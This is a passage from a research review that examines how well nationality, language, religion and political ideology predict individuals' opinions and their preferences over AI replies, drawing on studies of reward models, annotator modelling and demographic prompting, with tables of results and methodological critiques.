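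| Best version of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

Training for a country improved results by up to 4.9 percentage points for the weaker model and 0.5 for the stronger one. Most of the weaker model's gain came from ordinary training on the country's data, to which the new method added 1.3 points.

These gains may have little to do with nationality. Oh and colleagues did not train a comparison model on PRISM data from other countries, so their results cannot show whether a model learned what Chileans like or what PRISM participants like in general, such as direct answers and numbered lists. A model that starts out worse has more of these general preferences to learn, which would explain why OpenAssistant gained so much more than Tülu 3.

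One of the paper's examples of a distinctive preference supports this suspicion. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. One reply began to answer the question, while the other began, "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language", as if the chatbot were another learner. The Canadian gave the first reply 31 out of 100 and the second 11, but the shared model strongly favored the second. The shared model was probably wrong, and people in any country would probably have agreed with the Canadian, but the method would treat the mismatch as a sign of Canadian taste.

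The test groups were also small. Oh and colleagues used countries with more than 20 participants, so a test group of 15% could be as few as three or four people. The gain was largest in Mexico, where accuracy with the OpenAssistant model rose from 51.6% to as much as 67.7%. But the reported percentages imply that the Mexican test set held only 122 comparisons, so the standard error is at least 4.5 percentage points. With Tülu 3, the best result for Mexico was 53.6%, up from 51.6%.

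A second test in the paper does measure agreement with national averages. Oh and colleagues gave the reward models questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, and compared the models' scores for each answer with the share of people in a country who chose it. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the average for Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada rose from 83.0 to 89.7, although Australia's score fell slightly. They had selected these four countries partly because the new method had beaten ordinary training there in the first test.

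A model can match the distribution of answers in a country and still predict individuals' answers poorly. When a survey asked about the United States restoring diplomatic relations with Cuba, 54% of Mexican respondents approved, 24% disapproved and the rest gave no opinion. A model that reproduced these percentages would score 100 for matching the national distribution, but guessing "approve" for every Mexican respondent would be wrong 46% of the time.

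A more direct test of nationality would be to train one reward model on comparisons made by Chileans and another on the same number made by people from other countries, then compare how well each predicts the choices of Chileans who weren't in the training data. If both did equally well, the country label would not have improved prediction.

### Language, law and local knowledge

Nationality is much more useful for deciding what a reply needs to contain than for guessing a user's tastes. A tenant in Lyon who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs the French rule, whatever the tenant's values. The same goes for emergency numbers, school exams and tax deadlines. Country determines the right answer to such questions for nearly everyone who lives there, so using it doesn't treat a national average as a fact about one person.

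Taras and colleagues consider country a poor guide to values, but they write that it may be the best one for language and customs. They note that political and economic institutions mostly follow national borders, and that education and media tend to be similar within a country. Zhang and colleagues ran into such national differences when they prepared their survey. They had to drop a few requests outside the United States, such as one about getting a good score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

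Customs and taboos also matter to people who do not share them. An atheist in Brazil who asks for help with a condolence card to a devout colleague needs to know what the colleague's family would find comforting. Agarwal and colleagues asked their participants which answer is more typical of a country's values. That is the right question for a request like this, because it tests whether a model's answers reflect local norms, which the user may then follow or ignore.

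A country's norms can also conflict with a developer's other aims. Agarwal and colleagues found that training barely moved their models toward national averages on gender equality. They suggest that the models' earlier safety training limited the change, because matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work. Describing such a norm to a user who asks about it is different from giving advice that assumes the user accepts it.

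Country is an imperfect predictor even of language and custom. Half of the Indian participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey chose to read in English and half in Hindi. Taras and colleagues give the example of Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience. They argue that in such places the traditions of a particular people often matter more than national institutions.

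Language may also change which reply people prefer. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English, so an Indian user's choice of language can affect the values in the replies. The PRISM data that Oh and colleagues used are in English, even for participants from Chile and Mexico. The reward models could therefore learn these participants' preferences only for English replies, and might predict their choices less well in Spanish.

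## Religion and political ideology

Political ideology should help predict which of two replies a user prefers when the replies disagree on a political question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. People call themselves conservative largely because of what they think about subjects like taxes, guns or abortion, so the label is a good clue to their answers on those subjects. Ideology should hardly help when the replies differ only in style, as when one explanation of how to unblock a sink is clearer than another.

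A political label predicts a person's preferences well when the question is closely related to what defines the label. The same is true of religious labels, although "Catholic" can describe a person's upbringing as well as their beliefs.

### Votes compared with text ratings

Hu and Collier found that facts about Americans explained 72% of the variance in their 2012 presidential votes, while facts about raters explained about 10% or less of the variance in their ratings of texts. The voters all answered the same question but the raters judged different texts, so a fairer comparison uses only the disagreement among raters about the same text. Facts about the raters never explained more than 15% of that disagreement.

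However, the voting model behind the 72% figure also included political attitudes and behavior, so the figure does not show how well demographics alone predict votes. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarization has made votes easier to predict, while judging whether a tweet is hateful leaves more room for personal interpretation.

They also used profiles of 600 respondents to the same election survey to predict answers to 21 other questions. These are some of the results for one version of the profile:

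| Question | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Do you approve of how the president is handling the economy? | 66% |
| How much is the president to blame for poor economic conditions? | 61% |
| Should the government provide more services? | 48% |
| Should same-sex couples be allowed to marry? | 33% |
| How much attention do you pay to national politics on TV? | 28% |
| Should the law allow immigration checks on suspects? | 22% |

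The profiles best predicted answers to questions about the president, which are very close to questions about party. But political questions were not consistently easier to predict, since the profiles did worst on immigration.

Demographics alone predict votes much less well than demographics and party together. Models trained on the American National Election Studies, a series of surveys, used age, gender, race, education and income to predict how people outside the training data had voted. Across presidential elections from 1952 to 2020, they were right 63.9% of the time on average. Always guessing the winner would have been right more than half the time. Adding religion, church attendance, region, marital status and a few other attributes raised the average to 67.4%. Models that used party and the original five attributes were generally right at least 90% of the time from 1996 onward.

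If votes split evenly and every prediction were equally confident, 63.9% accuracy would correspond to about 8% of variance explained (R²), and 90% accuracy to about 64%. The true figure for demographics is probably higher than 8%, because some groups, such as Black voters, are much more predictable than others. Even so, most of the 72% must come from political attitudes and behavior.

Demographics have not become better predictors of votes over time. Between 2012 and 2020, party became more closely tied to education and less closely tied to race.

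### Opinion surveys

In most of the datasets that Sorensen and colleagues studied, a rater's demographic profile barely improved predictions. The clear exception was OpinionQA, a dataset built from US opinion polls and introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). Sorensen and colleagues randomly chose one round of these polls, with 77 questions and about 10,000 respondents. They trained a language model on half of the respondents and tested it on the rest. The table shows the model's accuracy and how much usable information each attribute supplied, measured by how much the attribute lowered the model's average loss.

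| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.0% | 0 |
| Sex | 52.1% | 0.003 |
| Education | 52.1% | 0.003 |
| Race | 52.5% | 0.006 |
| Attendance at religious services | 53.5% | 0.023 |
| Religious affiliation | 53.7% | 0.032 |
| Political party | 57.1% | 0.100 |
| Political ideology | 59.2% | 0.131 |
| All eleven recorded attributes | 61.0% | 0.185 |

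Sorensen and colleagues attribute the exception to political affiliation, which they expect to predict answers to a political survey. Ideology alone supplied about 70% as much information as the whole profile and over 20 times as much as race. They also divide the profile into "identity" and "value" attributes, presumably separating facts such as sex and race from party, ideology and religion. The identity attributes together supplied 0.022 bits and the value attributes 0.153, so a claim that "demographics predict opinions" would rest mostly on attitude variables.

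Knowing a person's political party did not improve predictions in another of Sorensen and colleagues' datasets, which recorded British people's opinions, even though the task seems similar. But that dataset held only about 3,100 ratings by 259 people, and the researchers warn that their model may not have had enough data.

Even on policy questions, ideology leaves much of the variation in people's answers unexplained. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) analyzed answers to 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 Americans and identified the single scale that explained the most variation. This scale ran from left to right and explained 32%, so most of the variation was not explained by left-right position. No other single score, including party, could have explained more.

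### Ideology compared with a person's other opinions

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, tested whether a person's other opinions predict their survey answers better than a profile of their demographics and ideology does. They had a version of GPT-3 predict the answers of 100 people for each of OpinionQA's 15 topics. The model was right 43% of the time with no information about the person and 47% with the profile. Eight of the person's other answers on the topic, chosen for their similarity to the question, raised accuracy to 52% without the profile and 54% with it.

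The profile helped much more on some topics than on others:

| Topic | No information | Profile | Profile and eight other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| Political views | 41% | 51% | 52% |
| Economic inequality | 38% | 47% | 55% |
| Misinformation | 48% | 48% | 54% |
| Trust in science | 52% | 50% | 59% |
| Gender and leadership | 50% | 45% | 59% |

Differences of two or three points could be chance, but the gains on guns, political views and economic inequality are too large for that. American parties take opposing positions on all three. On political views, the other answers added almost nothing to the profile, perhaps because they mostly revealed the person's ideology again. On guns they added 12 points, perhaps because one of them might reveal something that ideology does not, such as whether the person goes to gun shows.

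The experiment cannot show how much demographics contribute without ideology, because Hwang and colleagues did not report a test of demographics alone. The prompt they label "demographic-only" includes the person's party, ideology and religion. They also used an early language model without training it on the task, so a newer model might make better use of a profile.

Hwang and colleagues also compared pairs of people. Pairs who shared all recorded demographics had agreement scores of around 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers conclude that opinions and ideology do not predict each other well either, partly because around 80% of pairs with similar opinions had different ideologies. About 84% of all pairs had different ideologies, so 80% is only slightly below the rate expected by chance.

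A better comparison is between pairs of people who share an ideology and all pairs, counting two people as similar if at least 70% of their answers matched. On political views, 38% of pairs with the same ideology were similar, compared with 16% of all pairs. On privacy and surveillance, the figures were nearly the same, at 22% and 21%.

### Racial attitudes and offensive posts

The same mechanism affects ratings of offensive text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five contained swearing, and five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and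 resentment of minorities.

The table shows how these answers correlated with each person's average rating for a type of post. A negative number means that people who were more conservative, or held more racist beliefs, gave lower ratings. The figures in brackets are the variance explained.

| Rating | Racist beliefs | Conservative politics |
|---|---|---|
| How racist are the anti-Black posts? | −0.57 (33%) | −0.44 (19%) |
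| How offensive are the anti-Black posts? | −0.51 (26%) | −0.37 (14%) |
| How racist are the posts in African American English? | 0.09 (0.8%) | 0.08 (0.6%) |
| How offensive are the posts with swearing? | No clear link | 0.17 (3%) |

The rater's race mattered far less. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 0.3 standard deviations more offensive than White participants did. Because only 13% of the participants were Black, this difference explains about 1% of the variance.

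Racist beliefs predicted these ratings so well partly because the attitude questions overlap with the rating task. One post read, "Where is white history month?" Someone who resents attention to racial minorities is likely to agree with that post, and people seldom call a post racist if they agree with it. Participants also rated the posts before they answered the attitude questions, so the rating task may have influenced some of their answers.

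The percentages would be lower for single ratings, because averaging over five posts removes some noise. In a second study, 173 people rated selections from 571 posts and answered only one question from each attitude scale. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of anti-Black posts, but the link seems to have been much weaker, and politics had no clear effect on those ratings.

Conservatives in the second study rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. The direction of the political gap depended on the post. In the first study, conservatives were more lenient than liberals about anti-Black posts and stricter about swearing. Opposite gaps partly cancel in Hu and Collier's regression, which may be one reason removing politics from their analysis of Sap and colleagues' data lowered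 R² by only 0.5 percentage points.

Political ideology helps predict which of two replies a person will prefer when liberals and conservatives each object more to a different kind of content. If conservatives dislike swearing more than liberals do but mind stereotypes less, knowing a person's politics would help predict whether they prefer a crude joke or a prejudiced one. It would help little with two replies that contain neither swearing nor stereotypes.

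### Political slant in AI replies

People's judgments of political AI replies can depend less on party than one might expect. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), about 10,000 Americans compared replies from 24 models on 30 political topics and judged their slant. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. Stanford GSB, one researcher's business school, reports that for 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' replies.

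A Democrat and a Republican can agree that a reply about gun control leans left, even though only the Democrat likes the slant. A developer who asks raters which reply is more slanted may therefore find a small gap between the parties, but a much larger one when asking which reply they prefer.

The researchers also found that telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans, and made users more satisfied. On political questions, using the same instruction for every user may therefore reduce disagreement without anyone needing to know a user's party.

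Most conversations are not about politics, which may be why political groups ranked the models in HUMAINE so similarly.

### Religious affiliation and strength of belief

Strength of belief could predict some preferences much better than religious affiliation. Suppose that 80% of strong believers and 30% of everyone else prefer that a reply to a grieving user mention faith, and that 60% of Catholics but only 20% of people with no affiliation are strong believers. Then 60% of Catholics and 40% of unaffiliated people would prefer the reply that mentions faith. In a sample with equal numbers from each group, affiliation would explain 4% of the variance in choices, while strength of belief would explain 24%.

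In real data, strength of religious belief does not always predict answers much better than affiliation does. In the opinion survey that Sorensen and colleagues used, affiliation predicted answers slightly better than attendance at services did. Attendance is only a rough measure of strength of belief, since some people go to please their families and some believers stay home. Affiliation may also have indicated respondents' politics.

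Sorensen and colleagues tested how well 18 characteristics of raters predicted their ratings of hateful comments. The importance of religion in a rater's life was the most useful, ahead of race, gender and political affiliation. But it raised accuracy only from 70.5% to 71.4%, and it may have ranked first among 18 weak predictors partly by luck. The data did not include religious affiliation, so its predictive value cannot be compared with that of religious importance.

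There is very little evidence on whether religion predicts which AI replies a person prefers. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether knowing people's religious affiliation helped predict their choices in the PRISM conversations and found no benefit. Accuracy was 55.8% with affiliation and 56.6% without it, and both figures are uncertain by one or two percentage points. The test did not measure strength of belief.

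The test could also have missed a strong effect in the few conversations where religion matters. If affiliation raised accuracy from 55% to 70% in conversations about faith, death or sexual morality, and these made up 5% of the total, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.75 percentage points, too little for this test to detect.

Other recent research on religion and AI does not directly measure preferences over model outputs. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) asked 1,125 people to read ethical, moral and religious questions that might come up between two ordinary people. Participants rated how much they would expect an answer to mention religious ideas, practices or leaders, and the study compared the ratings of more and less religious participants. But a devout person may expect a friend to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so.

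*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested how 20 language models respond to questions about converting from one religion to another. An AI judge scored the answers, and every model treated some conversions more favorably than others. The pair of religions accounted for 30.2% of the variance in the scores. This figure does not measure how much believers and nonbelievers disagree about the replies.

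## Predicting individual raters from a demographic profile

Hu and Collier's regression left out group-by-item interactions. A language model that reads both the text and a description of the rater could learn such interactions, for example that older raters object to swearing but not to sarcasm. If demographic attributes matter mostly in this way, a language model should predict individual ratings much better with a profile than without one.

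Researchers have tried to predict individual raters' judgments from their demographic profiles in two ways. Some train a model on thousands of ratings together with facts about the people who gave them. Others use demographic prompting, which relies on what the model already associates with a profile such as "60-year-old Black woman".

### Real groups and shuffled groups

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, by Orlikowski and colleagues, trained a model to predict whether a given rater would call a given post toxic. It used data from 5,002 raters, who had each judged about 22 posts. The data came from the toxicity dataset in which Hu and Collier found that raters' characteristics explained the largest share of variance.

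One part of the model processes the post and is shared by all 5,002 raters. Each rater also has a small output layer, which is trained only on that person's judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues then inserted a layer for each demographic group between the two, so that all women, for example, shared a layer. They did this for gender, age, education and sexual orientation, one attribute at a time.

Extra layers can improve a model just by adding parameters. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the raters among the groups while keeping the group sizes the same, so the layer for women was used for a random mix of people. If gender carried useful information, the model should have performed better with the real groups than with the shuffled ones.

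The table shows some of the results in macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing toxic and non-toxic posts.

| Raters | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between the models was statistically significant, for these groups or any others.

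This result is limited evidence against the predictive value of demographics. Every version of the model had already learned from about 17 of each rater's own judgments, so the experiment tested only whether a group label adds anything to those judgments. It also left out race, the attribute that mattered most in Hu and Collier's analysis of the same dataset, and did not test attributes in combination.

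### How a profile can identify a person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues tested demographic profiles without individual information. They trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, on five kinds of ratings by Americans: the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. One version received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographic profile (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number for the rater, or both.

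When the researchers tested the model on new texts rated by people whose ratings it had been trained on, the attributes improved predictions slightly on all five tasks. Each rater's ID number improved them much more. The number contains no information about the person, but the model could learn from the training data that, for example, rater 72 is strict. Adding the attributes to the ID made no substantial difference.

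The researchers then tested the model on people who were not in the training data. Their IDs could not help, since the model had never seen them, and their demographic attributes hardly helped either. If the model had learned how age or race relates to ratings, that knowledge should have carried over to new people.

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using rare combinations of attributes to identify individual raters. If the training data include only one Asian woman in her early sixties with a graduate degree, and she finds almost every comment offensive, the model can learn to predict a high score whenever it sees that combination. This works well for her other ratings but may fail badly for another woman with the same profile.

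Small datasets often have few or no raters for a given combination of demographic attributes. Two genders, eight age brackets, three ethnic groups and three education levels make 144 combinations, and only 262 people rated the Reddit comments.

To test their suspicion, the researchers compared raters whose combination of demographic attributes was unique with raters who had one of the most common combinations. Including the attributes improved predictions mainly for the unique raters. It brought no consistent gain for raters with common combinations, even though the model had data on more people with those combinations and so had the best chance to learn what they shared.

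The safety task's 36,050 ratings come from only 104 raters, so the model had very few members of most groups to learn from. More raters might have helped, but the attributes were also of negligible help with new people in the sentiment task, which has 1,481 raters.

### Studies that found a benefit

Two earlier studies used the same toxicity dataset as *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* and found that demographics did help predict individual ratings. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) wanted to let a website choose whose views its toxicity filter reflects. The website might ask for a jury of six women and six men, and the system would predict how each juror would rate a comment. The system works like a film recommender, learning a set of numbers for each group and each rater.

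Gordon and colleagues measured the average error on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic):

| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.90 |
| Comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| Comment, groups and rater ID | 0.61 |

The groups reduced the error by 0.09 points, and the ID reduced it by another 0.20.

These results are compatible with Orlikowski and colleagues' failure to find a benefit, because the two studies used different baselines. Gordon and colleagues added demographic groups to a model that had no information about the rater, while Orlikowski and colleagues added them to one that already modeled the individual. A group label may well improve predictions for a new rater but become redundant once the model has been trained on some of that person's own ratings. Gordon and colleagues did not test a model with the rater's ID but without the groups,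 so it is unclear whether the groups were redundant in their system as well.

The studies also used different attributes. Gordon and colleagues included political affiliation and whether religion was important to the rater, so some of the 0.09 gain may come from attitudes rather than demographics.

The results in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) are harder to reconcile with the others. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein gave a language model a short description of each rater, which could include demographics, answers to a survey about the rater's online life, or both. The demographics again included political stance and the importance of religion. The survey asked, for example, which kinds of websites the rater used and whether toxic posts were a problem.

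| What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Comment only | 0.88 |
| Comment and ID | 0.92 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 |
| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |

Here the ID made predictions worse, whereas in *Beyond Demographics* it was the most useful information. The method probably explains the difference. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model used descriptions in words better than arbitrary labels. Their lowest error from combining an ID with demographics was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Gordon and colleagues' recommender on the same dataset. The amount of data may also matter, since each rater in this dataset judged only about 20 comments, compared with an average of at least 40 in the five tasks of *Beyond Demographics*.

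Descriptions may also improve predictions partly by identifying individual raters. The dataset had no rater IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater. A full description therefore usually identified a single person, and the test appears to have used new comments rated by people the model had already seen in training.

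The results for single attributes fit this explanation. With race alone, the error was 0.88, the same as with no information about the rater. With age alone it was 0.98, and with gender alone 1.0. Yet all the demographics together lowered it to 0.79. (The high errors for age and gender may also mean that training was unstable, since a model can always ignore useless information.)

But identifying individual raters can't fully explain this result. A model given only a rater's race, use of social media and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem also reached 0.79, and each combination of these answers was shared by 31 people on average. Of the three, only race is a demographic attribute. The most useful single item was the opinion about toxic posts, an attitude very close to the rating task.

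Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) challenge the negative result from 2023 in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They argue that Orlikowski and colleagues missed the value of demographics by using one attribute at a time and giving each rater a separate layer, which had too few examples to learn from. Their own model combines all the recorded attributes and learns to treat raters as similar if they tend to give the same labels.

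On the toxicity dataset, this model reached an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with a separate layer for each rater and no attributes. On a hate speech dataset, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608. A detailed profile therefore seems to represent people better than a separate layer does when each person has judged only about 20 texts.

However, Zhang and Çöltekin split the training and test data by text, not by rater, so many of the same people appear in both. Their toxicity profiles contain eight attributes, including political ideology and the importance of religion, and many are probably unique. Testing the model on new raters would show how much it learned about groups. The researchers could also give each rater someone else's profile throughout training and testing. If the model did just as well, it would be using the profiles to identify individual raters.

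For a developer serving a new user, the most relevant tests are those on new people. *Beyond Demographics* found almost no benefit from demographics in such tests, and Sorensen and colleagues found little outside political opinion polls. Demographics may still be among the more useful things a new user reveals. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025), which predicted Reddit users' verdicts from their self-disclosures, demographics worked better than any other type of disclosure but worse than five similar comments by the same user.

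### Giving a profile to an untrained model

Demographic prompting can fail for two reasons. The profile may contain little information about how the person rates texts, or the model may misuse the information, for instance by exaggerating a real difference between groups. A better model could fix only the second problem.

*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested 17 early models on seven datasets, two of which recorded the raters' own profiles. Adding these profiles to the prompt raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, one of the two best models, from 43% to 44% for toxicity and from 34% to 37% for sentiment. Profiles often changed many of a model's answers, in extreme cases more than 80%, but models whose answers changed more did not improve more. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also altered up to 35% of a model's predictions. A model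 that answers differently when told that the rater is a woman may therefore be reacting to the new wording rather than using knowledge of women.

Hu and Collier prompted six larger models to predict individual ratings in samples from four datasets. On five-point scales, the demographic profiles lowered the models' average error by 0.05 points for email politeness, 0.14 for tweet toxicity and 0.22 for the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used.

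Even these modest gains may not reflect better prediction of individuals. In the dataset with the largest gain, the predictions explained about one percentage point less of the variance in people's ratings when the models were given profiles. This measure depends on whether predictions rise and fall with the real ratings, not on whether they are too high or too low overall. The profiles therefore seem to have corrected the models' general severity without helping them predict who would give which rating. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, had little severity to correct, and profiles made its predictions on this dataset slightly worse by both measures.

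When one weak model predicted how toxic raters would find tweets, adding the raters' profiles to the prompt raised the variance it explained from 17% to 40%. But the raters' characteristics accounted for only 3% of the variance in that sample, so information about the raters can't explain the full 23-point gain. Perhaps the longer prompt made the task clearer.

Hu and Collier also found that, in the toxicity dataset, profiles helped most on texts that people disagreed about only slightly, with scores such as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Profiles helped less when scores ranged from 0 to 4. A profile may move a prediction from 3 to 4, but it rarely helps the model predict that a particular person will give a 0.

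### Predictions near the group's center

Zhong and colleagues tested demographic prompting on the World Values Survey. They took 1,000 respondents and 55 questions, and asked seven language models to answer as each person would. The profiles included age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. They measured each model's accuracy by correlating its 55 answers with the person's own, then averaging the correlations over all 1,000 people.

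They also measured how often a model's answers were more typical of a group than the person's own answers were. For each group, such as people with a university degree, they defined the centroid, or center, as the set of median answers to all the questions. They counted a person as homogenized if the model's answers were closer to the centroid than the person's real answers were.

Suppose there are only two questions, each on a 10-point scale, and the group's median answer to both is 5. A member who answered 8 and 3 is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, from the median. If the model predicts 6 and 5 for that person, the prediction is only 1 from the median, so the person counts as homogenized.

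As a baseline, the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another real person from the same group. The other person was closer to the center about half the time, as expected for two people picked at random. A rate well above 50% therefore means a model's simulated people are more typical of their groups than real people are.

| Model | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | People homogenized with profile |
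|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% |

Profiles raised the correlation for five of the seven models, but mostly for those that did badly without one. The best result with a profile, 0.62, was barely higher than the 0.60 that Qwen2.5-7B reached by giving the same answers for everyone. A model can score this high without information about the person because nearly everyone gives high answers to certain questions and low answers to certain others.

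Zhong and colleagues then used a permutation test to check whether the homogenization depended on people's real groups. They shuffled the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. If the real rate was higher than 95% of the shuffled rates, they concluded that the model was pulling people toward their own group's center and not just toward typical answers. Five models passed for all six attributes, and their real rates were on average 4.7 to 8.1 standard deviations above the shuffled ones.

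The test shows that the groups matter, but it doesn't measure how much. If a model's shuffled rates averaged 78% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a real rate of 83% would be five standard deviations higher and highly significant. But most of the homogenization would also occur with random groups.

Zhong and colleagues call this pattern "alignment by stereotyping". It is a problem for anyone who wants simulated people to be as varied as real ones, but it does not show that the models misuse the profile. A predictor that is given only a person's group keeps its expected error small by guessing close to the group's center. Always guessing the exact center would homogenize nearly everyone, even though it would be the best possible use of the label. A high rate of homogenization is therefore expected if the profile contains little information about the individual.

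The researchers also replaced the profile with a conversation between the user and a chatbot about careers or investments. Another language model had written the user's side from the person's demographic profile. Average homogenization fell from 66% to 44%, but moving predictions away from the group's center did not necessarily bring them closer to the person. For GPT-5.1, which had one of the largest drops in homogenization, the correlation with people's real answers also fell, from 0.61 to 0.54 for careers and 0.57 for investments.

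In a further check using 80 real conversations from PRISM, three of four models gave answers farther from the group's center with the conversations than with a profile. The check measured only distance from the center, not whether the answers suited the people better.

### Exaggerated and invented differences

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) provide clearer evidence of misuse in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. They tested 23 models on three of the tasks from *Beyond Demographics*: intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. Eleven were base models, which have learned only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests.

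The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings that members of a group actually gave. They did not just compare averages. In one of their examples, four men rated a comment 2, 2, 3 and 3 for offensiveness, while four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5. To turn the men's ratings into the women's, one would have to move them by a total of four steps, or one step per rating. If D is this average number of steps, the similarity between two sets of ratings is:

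s = 1 − D/4

The men's and women's ratings have a similarity of 0.75. Identical sets score 1, and sets at opposite ends of the scale score 0.

Without a profile, the models' ratings were generally most similar to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile moved the base models closer to every group. For the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but profiles moved them slightly closer to White raters and men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. The largest loss of similarity for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. A loss of 0.074 is equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step along the rating scale in the wrong direction.

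Occhipinti and colleagues say that demographic profiles improve predictions for majority groups and worsen them for minorities. This summary fits the results for race better than those for education, where profiles improved predictions for raters who had only finished high school and worsened them for raters with graduate degrees.

They also compared how much each group's average rating really differed from that of all raters with how much the profile changed the instruction-tuned models' average rating. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, some of the results are:

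| Task | Group | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black raters | +0.21 | +0.32 |
| Offensiveness | White raters | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Politeness | Asian raters | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Politeness | White raters | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The models exaggerated the difference in offensiveness ratings for Black raters by about half. They also predicted a difference for women, who rated offensiveness about the same as everyone else, and got the direction of the difference wrong for Asian raters. The models used the profiles incorrectly, since ignoring them for women and Asian raters would have brought the predictions closer to the real differences.

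The size of the real differences is uncertain because only 251 people rated offensiveness. The averages for Black and Asian raters probably depend on a few dozen people at most, so a few strict raters could change them noticeably.

The models' initial ratings also affected which groups seemed to gain. On offensiveness, the instruction-tuned models' ratings tended to move upward, away from the human ratings. If a model already rates comments as too offensive, even a correct upward adjustment for Black raters will make its predictions for them worse. On politeness, the initial ratings were much too low, so almost any upward change helped. Only 5 of the 11 profiles changed the politeness ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. As with Hu and Collier's models, some of the gains came from correcting the general level of the ratings rather than from capturing how the group differed.

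### Longer profiles

Even if a single attribute predicts little, several together might predict more. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, used five small models to test every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets. They measured agreement with individual ratings using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

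On the dataset of toxic posts, four of the five models did best with one to three attributes. Mistral's agreement, for example, rose from 0.276 without a profile to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. No model did best with all eight attributes. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile, and adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252.

Part of this pattern could be luck. Eight attributes can form 56 combinations of three but only one full profile, and the best of 56 attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if all are equally good on average. But luck can't explain all of it, because the 70 combinations of four generally did no better than the shorter profiles. One model also departed from the pattern, doing best on sentiment with five attributes.

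Kamruzzaman and colleagues also checked whether the attributes that best predicted people's ratings were the ones that helped the language models most. The correlation was not statistically significant for any of the 25 pairs of model and task. With as few as five attributes per task, only a very strong correlation would have been detectable, but the correlations were positive for some pairs and negative for others, with no clear pattern.

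In a task about emotions, giving Mistral the person's age raised its accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, while every profile made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate. The people, texts and correct answers were the same for all the models, so the models must have reacted differently to the same profile information.

### Telling a weak label from a misused one

A language model may predict a person's ratings poorly because the profile contains too little information or because the model misuses it. To tell which, researchers can first measure how well a simple model trained on real ratings does with the same profile. Hu and Collier made this kind of comparison for 21 questions from the 2012 US election survey. One of the best language models, Tulu-2-70b-dpo, recovered about 81% of the variance that a regression on people's real answers could explain, without any training on those answers. Smaller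 models did much worse with the same profiles, so they failed partly because they misused the information.

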